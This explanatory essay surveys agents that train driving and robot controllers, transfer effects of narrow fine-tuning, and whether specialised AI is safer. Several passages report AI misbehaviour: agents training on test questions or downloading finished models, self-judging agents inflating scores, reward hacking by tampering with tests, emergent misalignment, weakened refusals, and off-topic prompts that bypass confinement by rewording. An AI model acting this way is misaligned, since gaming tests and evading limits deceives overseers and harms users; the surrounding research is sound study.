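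Language models have written traffic-signal programs in a similar way. The agent in *EvolveSignal* (2025) revises fixed signal timings for a single junction, and the programs in *EvoSignal* (2026) run without the language model once written. So a general-purpose model can produce controllers for both jobs without learning either job in its weights. However, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Code Evolution for Control* that control programs evolved by a language model earned less reward on average than neural networks, although the programs were easier to inspect.

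*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the third option. The system combines an existing driving network with hand-over rules, planning programs and conventional controllers. For example, the network may steer while a program sets the speed. Coding agents study records of past drives and revise the programs and rules, while all the networks stay frozen. On 36 simulated routes reserved for testing, one driving network scored 25 by itself, and successive versions of the system raised that to 36, 44 and 52. People designed the overall framework, so the agents deserve only part of the credit.

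### Training a driver in a simulator

Training a new network takes more steps. The agent first has to choose the network's inputs and outputs. Then it needs driving experience, and according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), reinforcement learning needs far more of it than anyone could safely collect on real roads. So the agent needs a simulator and permission to install and run it. Simulators that represent traffic as lists of vehicles and lanes produce experience much faster than those that draw realistic pictures.

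Next, the agent has to write a reward. The one in *DriveZero* (2026) combines penalties for serious events, a single bonus for reaching the goal, and six scores for safety, compliance and comfort. A reward can easily go wrong. If a collision subtracts 100 points and arriving adds 10, a beginner that crashes on nine trips out of ten averages −89, while a car that never moves gets 0, so the car may learn to stay still. *MILER* (2026) warns of this outcome and avoids it partly by keeping the penalties mild at the start of training.

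Language models can already help with this step. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots, a training program tested them, and GPT-4 revised them using the results. GPT-4's reward functions matched or beat human-written ones on 15 of 20 hand-manipulation tasks and on every task in a second set. People still supplied the environment and the training program.

Training a network can take only modest computing power. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) reports training one for CARLA in 12 hours on two gaming graphics processors (GPUs). That network learned from human drivers' corrections, which an agent would also have to obtain. Learning by trial and error can take much more computing and be hard to reproduce. In *What Emerges and What Breaks*, an attempt to reproduce a leading simulated driver did not reach the original's performance.

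The agent then has to test the network on routes it did not train on. *Learning from Human Driving* multiplies the share of the route completed by a score for violations, so a car that completes 90 per cent of a route with a violation score of 0.6 gets 0.54. The test's coverage matters as much as the score. The network in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) drove for hours without a collision, but it was alone on the road. Its developer notes that this does not show how the network would handle traffic, pedestrians or traffic rules.

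Someone other than the agent should control the test. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) reports that agents are useful for proposing changes to a program, but that letting them also judge the changes inflates the scores. In *AgentMoT* (2026), a coding agent repairs a simulated driving system, and the researchers review its repairs before the next round of training. The agent would also need access to a real car's computer to install the finished network there, and a simulator can't provide that access.

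### Agents that trained working controllers

*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested agents on most of these steps with a humanoid robot instead of a car. The simulated robot had to copy 20 seconds of recorded movement, such as dancing, sprinting, or falling and getting up. Each agent had four hours and one GPU to produce a network that receives 160 numbers and adjusts 29 joints 50 times a second. The benchmark supplied the recordings, the simulated environment and a standard training program, and the agent decided what to train. The finished network was then tested under changes the agent had not seen, including pushes, delays, sensor errors and different terrain.

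These are averages over five movements for six of the eleven agents:

| Agent's model | Position error (mm) | Survival (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6 | 98.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.9 | 93.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.4 | 26.5 |

The best agents clearly produced working controllers. A language model that takes seconds to answer could not have adjusted the joints itself, so the new networks can do something the models that built them cannot. However, Ma and colleagues tested only in simulation and report one selected run for each task. Copying a recorded movement is also simpler than driving among other road users, whose behaviour depends on what the car does.

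Another task in the benchmark required agents to estimate the position of a block from camera images by any method. GPT-6 Astra trained a small network as a backup for when the depth readings were unreliable. People had set the overall goal, as in all of these experiments, but nobody had told the agent to train a network.

Agents did much worse when the final test differed from their practice tests. In two tasks that involved training small vision-language-action models, Ma and colleagues disturbed the scenes in ways they had not revealed to the agents. Success rates were 19 and 41 percentage points lower than in the last tests the agents ran themselves. Several agents had invented disturbances to practise on, but none closed the gap.

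### Setting up the task

The agents in the humanoid test did not have to build the environment, which is one of the hardest steps. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tested agents on this step. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents in robotics, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 built environments that ran without errors in nine of ten attempts on each of three tasks, but training in them never produced a successful policy. The specialised system in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, which tracks how the parts of a task depend on one another, succeeded in nine, four and four of ten attempts on the three tasks.

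Unlike a syntax error, a reward for the wrong behaviour doesn't stop the program with an error message. The agent discovers the problem only when the trained robot fails, and then it has to work out whether the reward, the inputs or the training was at fault. Sonnet 4.6 is weaker than the best models in *RLE-Bench*, so newer agents might do better.

On real robots, people have had to help with this step. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents first built safety limits, a program that returns the objects to their starting places, and an automatic test of success, using examples and feedback from people. The agents then worked alone, running trials on the robots and changing the training code. *ENPIRE* reports success rates of 99 per cent on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a cable tie.

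That figure allows the robot eight attempts. If the attempts were independent, a policy that worked only 44 per cent of the time would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Xiao and colleagues point out that the attempts are not independent, because the robot sees its earlier failure, and they count recovery as part of the skill. The real world was still much harder than the simulator. All three agents tested learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robot when they had to use hand-written rules.

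*From Digital to Physical* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a different agent. Its policies succeeded in 68 per cent of trials on four real-robot tasks, compared with 51 per cent for reference policies with the same budget. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, each task had only 10 or 18 trials, so luck could account for part of the gap.

### Agents that train language models

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tested whether agents can train models like the ones they run on. The agents had ten hours on one GPU to post-train small language models, which means turning raw text predictors into useful assistants. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent on the tests, while the developers' own versions of the models averaged 51.1 per cent. Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model.

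Later agents came closer. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), one small model scored 4.5 per cent before post-training. The agent GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 36.5 per cent, while the developer's version scores 44.8 per cent. The agent achieved about 80 per cent of the developer's improvement, though it had far less time and computing power than a company normally uses.

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) set agents six larger tasks, three of which involve training language models, and compared the results with published human recipes and established software on the same machines. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human reference on five tasks and scored 53.3 per cent against 53.9 on the sixth, training a coding agent by reinforcement learning. Its average over the six tasks was 1.25 times the reference, but one task accounts for much of that lead, and without it the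 average would be about 1.14 times. The references are existing recipes that Zhou and colleagues adapted to the time limit, so no human team competed under the same conditions.

The other ten agents averaged 0.60. In the task where Opus 5.5 had its largest lead, agents gave a small model extra training before a fixed course of reinforcement learning. Four of the eleven agents made the model worse than it would have been without the extra training, so an agent that can start a training run can also cause negative transfer.

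In these tests, the agent trains another model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a system, SEAL, that comes closer to literal self-modification. A language model writes its own training examples and chooses settings such as the learning rate, and an ordinary training program then updates the model's weights. SEAL rewards the model when an update leads to correct answers, so the model gradually learns to write better examples and choose better settings.

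The main test used eight puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The model solved none of them without updating itself. It then wrote five updates per puzzle. Before it had practised writing updates, 8 of the 40 worked (20 per cent), and after practice 29 did (72.5 per cent). The researchers had picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right training, so the result does not show that it could teach itself an arbitrary skill. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that the model controls only the data and settings, while people set the procedure that changes the weights.

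### Engineering and research

These tests all have a score that the agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for the language model, plus GPUs. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. People fixed one fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite.

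The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their language-model budget, although the papers repeatedly fell short in the agents' own reviews. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way.

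Building a driving controller to a fixed specification is more like the scored tests, so this failure does not rule it out. But somebody has to decide whether the specification describes good driving and whether the tests are thorough enough. Kirgis and colleagues found agents weak at that kind of judgement.

AI companies make stronger claims about their own systems. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' capabilities and safety does not mention this contribution. Companies' figures on how much of their research AI does are also self-reported, so they are weaker evidence than tests outsiders can repeat.

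### Does a second network count as transfer?

When a language model agent trains a driving network from random weights, the new network reuses none of the language model's weights, so this doesn't count as transfer between networks. The language model's knowledge does shape the reward, the code and the tests, but a human engineer's knowledge would shape them in the same way, and that wouldn't count as transfer between networks either.

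*RESET* (2026) shows how much can carry over outside a network's weights. Its agents write and practise programs for robots in simulated worlds. The researchers reused the worlds and success tests made for one robot with three others. For a humanoid, the agent wrote 86.7 per cent of the skills from scratch, so the useful things it inherited were mainly good worlds to practise in and reliable tests of success. The robot still succeeded in 77 per cent of simulated trials on average.

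Whether to call this transfer matters much more for understanding what a particular network has learned than for understanding what the whole system can do. A system that trains a driving network and then runs it can drive, whichever set of weights contains the skill. If someone deletes the new network, the language model drives no better than before, but it can train another one as long as it still has the simulator, the computing time and permission to use them.

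## When a language model is trained on one thing, what else changes?

Fine-tuning a language model on one subject changes weights it also uses for other subjects, so its behaviour on those subjects can change too. These changes can affect the model's skills (what it can do, such as solving equations) and its dispositions (what it tends to do, such as refusing to help with a crime). A disposition here means a pattern of behaviour and need not involve wishes or feelings.

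### Keeping the skill but losing the goal

An older experiment shows that a game-playing network can keep its skills in a new setting without pursuing the goal its trainers intended. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and nothing else earned reward. They then moved the coin to random places. The networks still reached the end of the level competently but generally ignored the coin.

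Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The network stays competent in a new situation but acts as though it had a goal its designers didn't intend. Dying or getting stuck would have been a failure of skill instead. The cause resembles shortcut learning, since "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the networks became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that networks trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle a coin anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which the network keeps learning in the altered levels without any reward there.

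Sometimes a training reward fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had made colour matter more than shape.

### Does training on maths improve anything else?

Researchers have studied the spread of skills in language models mainly through mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. For each test, they calculated the relative gain over the same model before fine-tuning. They averaged the gains over a group of tests and compared the result with the average gain in maths:

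$$TI = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}}$$

A positive transferability index, $TI$, means that the other tests improved along with maths.

The index depended strongly on the method of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers token by token, usually answers from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that reach a correct result more likely. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the index was negative for all nine models in the main comparison trained by supervised fine-tuning and positive for four of the five trained by reinforcement learning.

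Those models also differed in their starting points and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on about 47,000 maths problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
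| Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on maths alone improved every score. Supervised fine-tuning raised the maths, science and planning scores but lowered the other six. Some of this apparent catastrophic forgetting may be a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of ability. On a true-or-false test, guessing would be right about half the time, but the fine-tuned model scored 2.3, which suggests that it rarely gave a usable answer. When a user asked it for a resignation email, it deliberated with words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", as it had learned to do on maths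 problems.

The index can mislead because it uses relative gains. On the last four tests in the table, the reinforcement learning version gained 182, 9, 1 and 14 per cent, an average of 52. Its average gain in maths was 176 per cent, so its index is 29. Almost nine tenths of that 52 per cent average comes from the questions about a passage, on which the original model scored only 10. Without that test, the index would be about 5.

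A small gain in maths also distorts the index. Huan and colleagues trained another version on answers without written reasoning, and its maths barely improved. It did no better than the first supervised version on science, coding, planning and health care, yet its index for those tasks was 741.5, compared with 68.6 for the first version, because the index divides by the gain in maths.

### Longer training and more examples

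Later experiments suggest that supervised fine-tuning did badly partly because the training was too short. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 20,480 maths problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. After eight passes, the model had also improved on coding, science and following instructions. Several scores fell before they recovered, so an early test would have missed the improvement.

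Repetition mattered more than the number of different problems. With the same number of training steps and batch size, training on 2,500 problems eight times led to a science score of 59.9 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for training on 20,000 problems once. But much longer training at a high, constant learning rate made the model worse even at maths.

The amount of data also differs between the two methods. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning in their set-up used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning usually used one correct answer. Reinforcement learning on maths raised their model's average score on a range of other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning matched this when it used the same total of about 138,000 attempts, including wrong ones, and did better with the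 best mixture of data.

That is a weaker defence of supervised fine-tuning than it sounds, because 90 per cent of the best mixture was written by the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The result shows that a model can gain the benefits of reinforcement learning by imitation, but not that an engineer could have skipped reinforcement learning and got the same result.

Reinforcement learning does not always transfer well either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on Huan and colleagues' maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse on every test outside maths. The worked answers used for fine-tuning came from a larger Qwen model, so they may have suited Qwen better.

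Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain such differences with a simplified mathematical model in which a language model chooses a strategy for each problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems support most, along with the model's original preferences among them, and suppresses the rest. Let $S$ be the strategies that survive and $M$ the ones that work on a new task. If the model always carries out its strategy correctly, its chance of success on that task changes from $P(M)$ to

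$$\frac{P(S \cap M)}{P(S)}$$

Suppose a model uses algebra on 50 per cent of attempts, systematic search on 30 per cent and rough estimation on 20 per cent, and maths training keeps only algebra and search, in the same ratio. Its success rate then rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent (50/80) on a new task that needs algebra, but falls from 20 per cent to zero on one that needs estimation. The same training causes both changes, so we cannot tell from the model's maths performance whether it will do better or worse on a new task.

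The Qwen model's answers partly fit this picture. After training, the average number of different strategies it used in 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have used those strategies if it had made more attempts, so this doesn't prove that training created them.

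### Six kinds of reasoning

Mathematics is an unusual subject because language models see so much of it in pretraining. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of task: maths, coding, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples of one kind of task, then tested them on all six.

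The models got better at maths, coding and science when they trained on examples from other subjects. They improved little at logic, program prediction and tables unless they trained on examples of the same kind. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned a lot about maths, coding and science in pretraining, and that almost any reasoning practice could bring this knowledge out. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the pretraining data. Training on other subjects also raised scores more on easy maths and coding tests than on hard ones.

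The gap can be large on zebra puzzles, in which the player works out from clues which person lives in which house, keeps which pet and so on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six kinds of task, including these puzzles, and it scored 39.4 on them. Three models of the same size that other developers had trained mainly on maths and science scored 1 or less.

A model trained on 3,000 examples from each subject did about as well on each one as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. Harder training data was riskier. A model trained on difficult maths problems scored 21.7 per cent on a maths competition, compared with 15.8 per cent for one trained on a wider range of problems. But it scored 73.1 per cent on simple programming tasks, while the other model scored 82.3 per cent.

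### From games to mathematics

If reasoning practice brings out knowledge that a model already has, the practice material need not contain much of that knowledge. Ren and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, an answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The game requires only basic arithmetic, but solving it takes trial and error. The researchers fine-tuned models on 20,000 worked games in which a larger model tried combinations, checked them and went back when they failed.

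| Model and training data | Competition maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Maths, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Maths, with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| InternLM2.5-20B, before | 1.7 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 51.1 |
| Countdown | 2.3 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 39.6 |
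| Maths, with full reasoning | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.4 | 46.9 |

Training Qwen on worked examples of a number game prepared it better for a maths competition than training it on neat solutions to real maths problems. The habit of searching and checking probably carried over from the game to the maths. InternLM is a larger model but started out much weaker at maths, and the same game examples barely helped it there. Searching and checking are of little use when a model has too little mathematical knowledge to apply them.

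Reinforcement learning on games gives similar results. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), a language model trained on several kinds of logic puzzle improved on maths tests by 8.22 per cent on average. It improved most on medium to fairly hard problems. The training had little effect, or a slightly negative one, on the easiest problems, which need routine calculation, and the hardest, which need specialised tricks. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that training on visual games made a model better at maths problems that include pictures and left its general visual abilities about the same, whereas models trained directly on maths often lost some of those abilities.

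How the model practises also matters. In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models played competitive text games against themselves and then took maths tests with no maths training in between. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that this kind of practice tends to teach tricks for particular games, because the reward depends only on who wins. It gives extra weight in training to games in which the model's reasoning is more abstract and develops as the game goes on, and reports strong transfer to maths and coding.

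### When better reasoning weakens refusals

Training a model in a skill can also change its dispositions, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave their models such requests before and after the maths training. The models became much more likely to comply when the training data included full reasoning, but changed much less when it included only the final solutions to the same problems. The mathematics itself was therefore not the main cause.

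The models often produced a justification before complying with a harmful request. An answer would begin with a warning, followed by reasoning that the request might be for educational purposes, and then the harmful details. This pattern appeared in 6.3 per cent of answers before training, 31.0 per cent after training on final solutions and 67.3 per cent after training on full reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways round obstacles, including refusals. The study started from models without any post-training, so the same maths training might affect a finished assistant less.

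### Insecure code and harmful answers

In the best-known case of narrow training changing a model's behavior more broadly, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this effect emergent misalignment, and Nature later published the work. A model is misaligned if it behaves against its developers' intentions.

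According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the harmful answers were responses to open-ended questions about topics such as power and social views. This effect differs from an ordinary jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to carry out requests it would normally refuse. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a direct harmful request, yet give a harmful answer to a question that did not ask for one.

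Later researchers produced the same effect as insecure code by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Since the effect appears with several subjects and several companies' models, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a related effect from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as tampering with a programming test instead of writing a program that passes it. Models that learned to cheat this way during reinforcement learning also misbehaved more in situations unrelated to the tests. These models learned from a reward, whereas the models with emergent misalignment were trained to copy bad answers.

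Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the amount of misalignment varied from question to question. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no convincing example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Other researchers have avoided the broad effect by adding a penalty to the loss that grows as the model's outputs move away from the original model's. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to find it easily.

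### Looking inside the models

To find out what changes in such a model, researchers examine its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes text. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. They then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to work out what it stands for.

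*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a feature that was especially effective at pushing a model towards misalignment. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a different character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a type of character rather than a single trait.

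A feature that is active during bad behaviour might still not cause it. To test for a causal role, researchers use steering, which changes the activations while the model is running and leaves the weights alone. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and $v$ is the pattern that corresponds to a feature, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ adds the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

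*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak characters, and weakened features for safety and for the model's role as an assistant. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering could also return the misaligned models almost to their original behaviour. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

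### Do dispositions spread further than skills?

These results suggest that fine-tuning may spread a disposition widely because it only has to strengthen a trait the model already represents, while a new skill may require information the model lacks. A language model's training text describes thousands of villains, so a few examples of bad advice may be enough to make it answer like one. But if the model has never learned how to solve a certain type of puzzle, training it on other subjects won't teach it the method.

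The smallest fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment fits this explanation well. In the simplest version of LoRA, called rank 1, the correction to a frozen weight matrix consists of one column of numbers, $b$, multiplied by one row, $a$. For a matrix of 64 by 64 weights, that is 128 trainable numbers instead of 4,096. When the layer receives an input $x$, it computes

$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

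The product $a \cdot x$ is a single number, so the correction can only add more or less of one fixed pattern, $b$. This is much like steering, except that the strength depends on the input. A single correction of this kind can cause emergent misalignment. It can store little new knowledge about how to be harmful in many subjects, so most of that knowledge must already be in the frozen weights.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well-behaved its answer would be afterwards. So where the misalignment appears depends on how the model already processed the question, as well as on the new examples. For skills, the zebra puzzles and InternLM's poor results with Countdown suggest that reasoning practice helps little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

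But skills can also spread from very little training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen maths model by reinforcement learning on a single problem, and its score on a test of 500 maths problems rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. One problem cannot teach that much mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability already. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens what is already there, but counts against a general rule that dispositions spread further than skills.

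Emergent misalignment also affects answers to some questions more than others, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply turns up one trait, unless some questions involve that trait more. Vetter and colleagues also found changes in many features, so a single harmful character is probably too simple a description, even if one feature can have a large effect.

The usual tests may also exaggerate the difference between changes in disposition and changes in skill. A maths problem usually has one right answer, and a model that makes a single mistake gets no credit, but a question about what to do with great power has many harmful answers, and a small change in tone may produce one. So the same amount of change inside the model could appear as a large change in disposition and none in skill. None of these experiments measured both on a common scale.

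The distinction between what a model already represents and what it does not fits the evidence better than the distinction between dispositions and skills. A language model that has read widely but never processed a picture already represents how a villain talks and a good deal of mathematics. It does not represent how to judge the distance to a van from a camera image, and training on maths problems or insecure code would not teach it that.

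## Does specialisation make an AI system safe?

The traffic-light controller cannot drive, plan a cyberattack or copy itself to another computer. Schiappa and Rudd relied on limits like these in 2017 when they argued that warnings of an AI takeover were overblown. But whether being unable to do other tasks prevents a system from becoming dangerous depends on the kind of danger.

Inferring safety from specialisation works best for loss of control, in which a system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. To do this, a system would need many skills outside its job, such as obtaining computing power and evading attempts to shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts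 the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence, and a robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A future car that outperformed every human driver would have both intelligence and autonomy, but Casper and colleagues consider its loss-of-control risk negligible because it would lack generality.

### Harm without a second skill

Such a car could still run people over, and every copy would have the same faults. Suppose 100,000 cars share one network and each drives 50 kilometres a day. If a fault causes one collision per million kilometres, a single car will have one about every 55 years, but the fleet will have five a day. Casper and colleagues add that a car that has learned to drive safely among people may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which may behave differently.

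A system that only produces recommendations or scores can also do harm. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) favour specialised systems, but warn that a recommendation algorithm can threaten democracies just by suggesting content, if people act on the hate speech it amplifies. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) also prefer narrow tools, but acknowledge that the record of such tools in criminal justice shows they are not guaranteed to be safe. If a face-matching network picks out the wrong person, the police may arrest someone innocent.

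The inference also assumes that nobody will retrain the system. Retraining hardly matters for the small traffic-light controller, because anyone able to turn it into a driver could do almost as well starting from random weights. It is a bigger concern when the old network gives a real head start. For example, a network that identifies car models in camera pictures would probably be a useful starting point for one that identifies people.

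### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", many services performing bounded tasks such as translation, rather than one agent pursuing its own goals. One service could develop new ones, so the collection could keep gaining abilities without any single system modifying itself. For example, a traffic department could ask that service for a driving network and leave its signal controller unchanged.

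Drexler expected the services together to reach superhuman levels, so he did not infer safety from a lack of ability. He thought that bounded tasks, human guidance and services that check one another would make such a system easier to control. He argued that a service with a bounded task could still know a great deal about the world; a translation service, for example, translates better with broad knowledge. He also warned of many risks, including bad actors who use the services and developers who use them to build dangerous agents.

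He published his report shortly before GPT-2 came out and wrote little in it about what soon became the usual way of building AI services, which is to train one general-purpose model at great expense and adapt it cheaply to many tasks. Suppose a separate system for each task costs $10 million, while a general model costs $900 million plus $1 million per adaptation. For 100 tasks, both approaches cost $1 billion. After that, each new task costs a tenth as much with the general model, so automation can spread much faster than if developers built every service from scratch.

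Services based on the same model can all inherit its flaws, however different their tasks look. But few companies can afford to train the leading models, so regulators have fewer developers to supervise.

A general model can still provide a bounded service. Software around the model can clear its memory before each request, give it only the information the task requires, and reject any answer not on a fixed list. A car can hand control to a simpler system when its camera images look unlike the training data. Such designs preserve Drexler's distinction between broad knowledge and a bounded task, as long as these limits work.

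### How well does a prompt confine a model?

In the simplest design, the boundary is a written instruction to do only one job. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this with 20 open models. They gave each model 21 different roles, such as scheduling medical appointments, and told it which requests to accept and which to refuse. They then asked it exam questions on unrelated subjects, first plainly and then reworded to look like part of the job. On average, the models failed to refuse 12.24 per cent of the plain questions and 70.72 per cent of the reworded ones. These are results in English for four of the models, in per cent:

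| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |

Mistral refused more of the reworded questions than any other model tested, but it also turned away more than a quarter of the people it was supposed to help. Prompts that directed the models back to their instructions improved the results considerably.

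The test does not measure how often a confined model would help with something dangerous, because an appointment assistant that answers a physics question does no harm. Newer models may also follow their instructions better. But the results show that a prompt does not remove a model's other abilities, and that a user can often reach them by rewording a request. Developers can add further barriers. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), for example, investigates whether a model's internal activity can reveal that a request is outside the model's assigned task.

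### The case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. By this definition, a translation service that runs on an enormous language model is specialised if it offers only translation. The definition suits their argument about how to organise software, but it is little help in judging what a user might get out of the model by rewording a request.

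Part of the argument for specialisation concerns security. Developers of general models collect training data from much of the web, where private information and deliberately planted falsehoods are hard to find and remove. Models that accept longer inputs also give attackers more room to construct a jailbreak. With specialised components, engineers can apply the principle of least privilege, giving each component only the access it needs. If an attacker takes over a signal controller that has no internet connection and can only choose among safe phases, the damage is limited to that junction. Engineers can also test or replace such a component without touching the rest of the system.

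Relins and Birks add that developers of a narrow tool have to define a correct answer before they can train it. The developers can then measure how often the tool is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for one ethnic group than another. A general model's summary of a witness statement has no comparable standard, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

This advantage comes partly from the form of the output. When Jacob and colleagues had Llama choose one of eight signal phases, they could measure the resulting queues just as they would for a specialised controller. A general model limited to such a list is easier to test than one that writes free text, though its errors may still be harder to predict than a specialised controller's.

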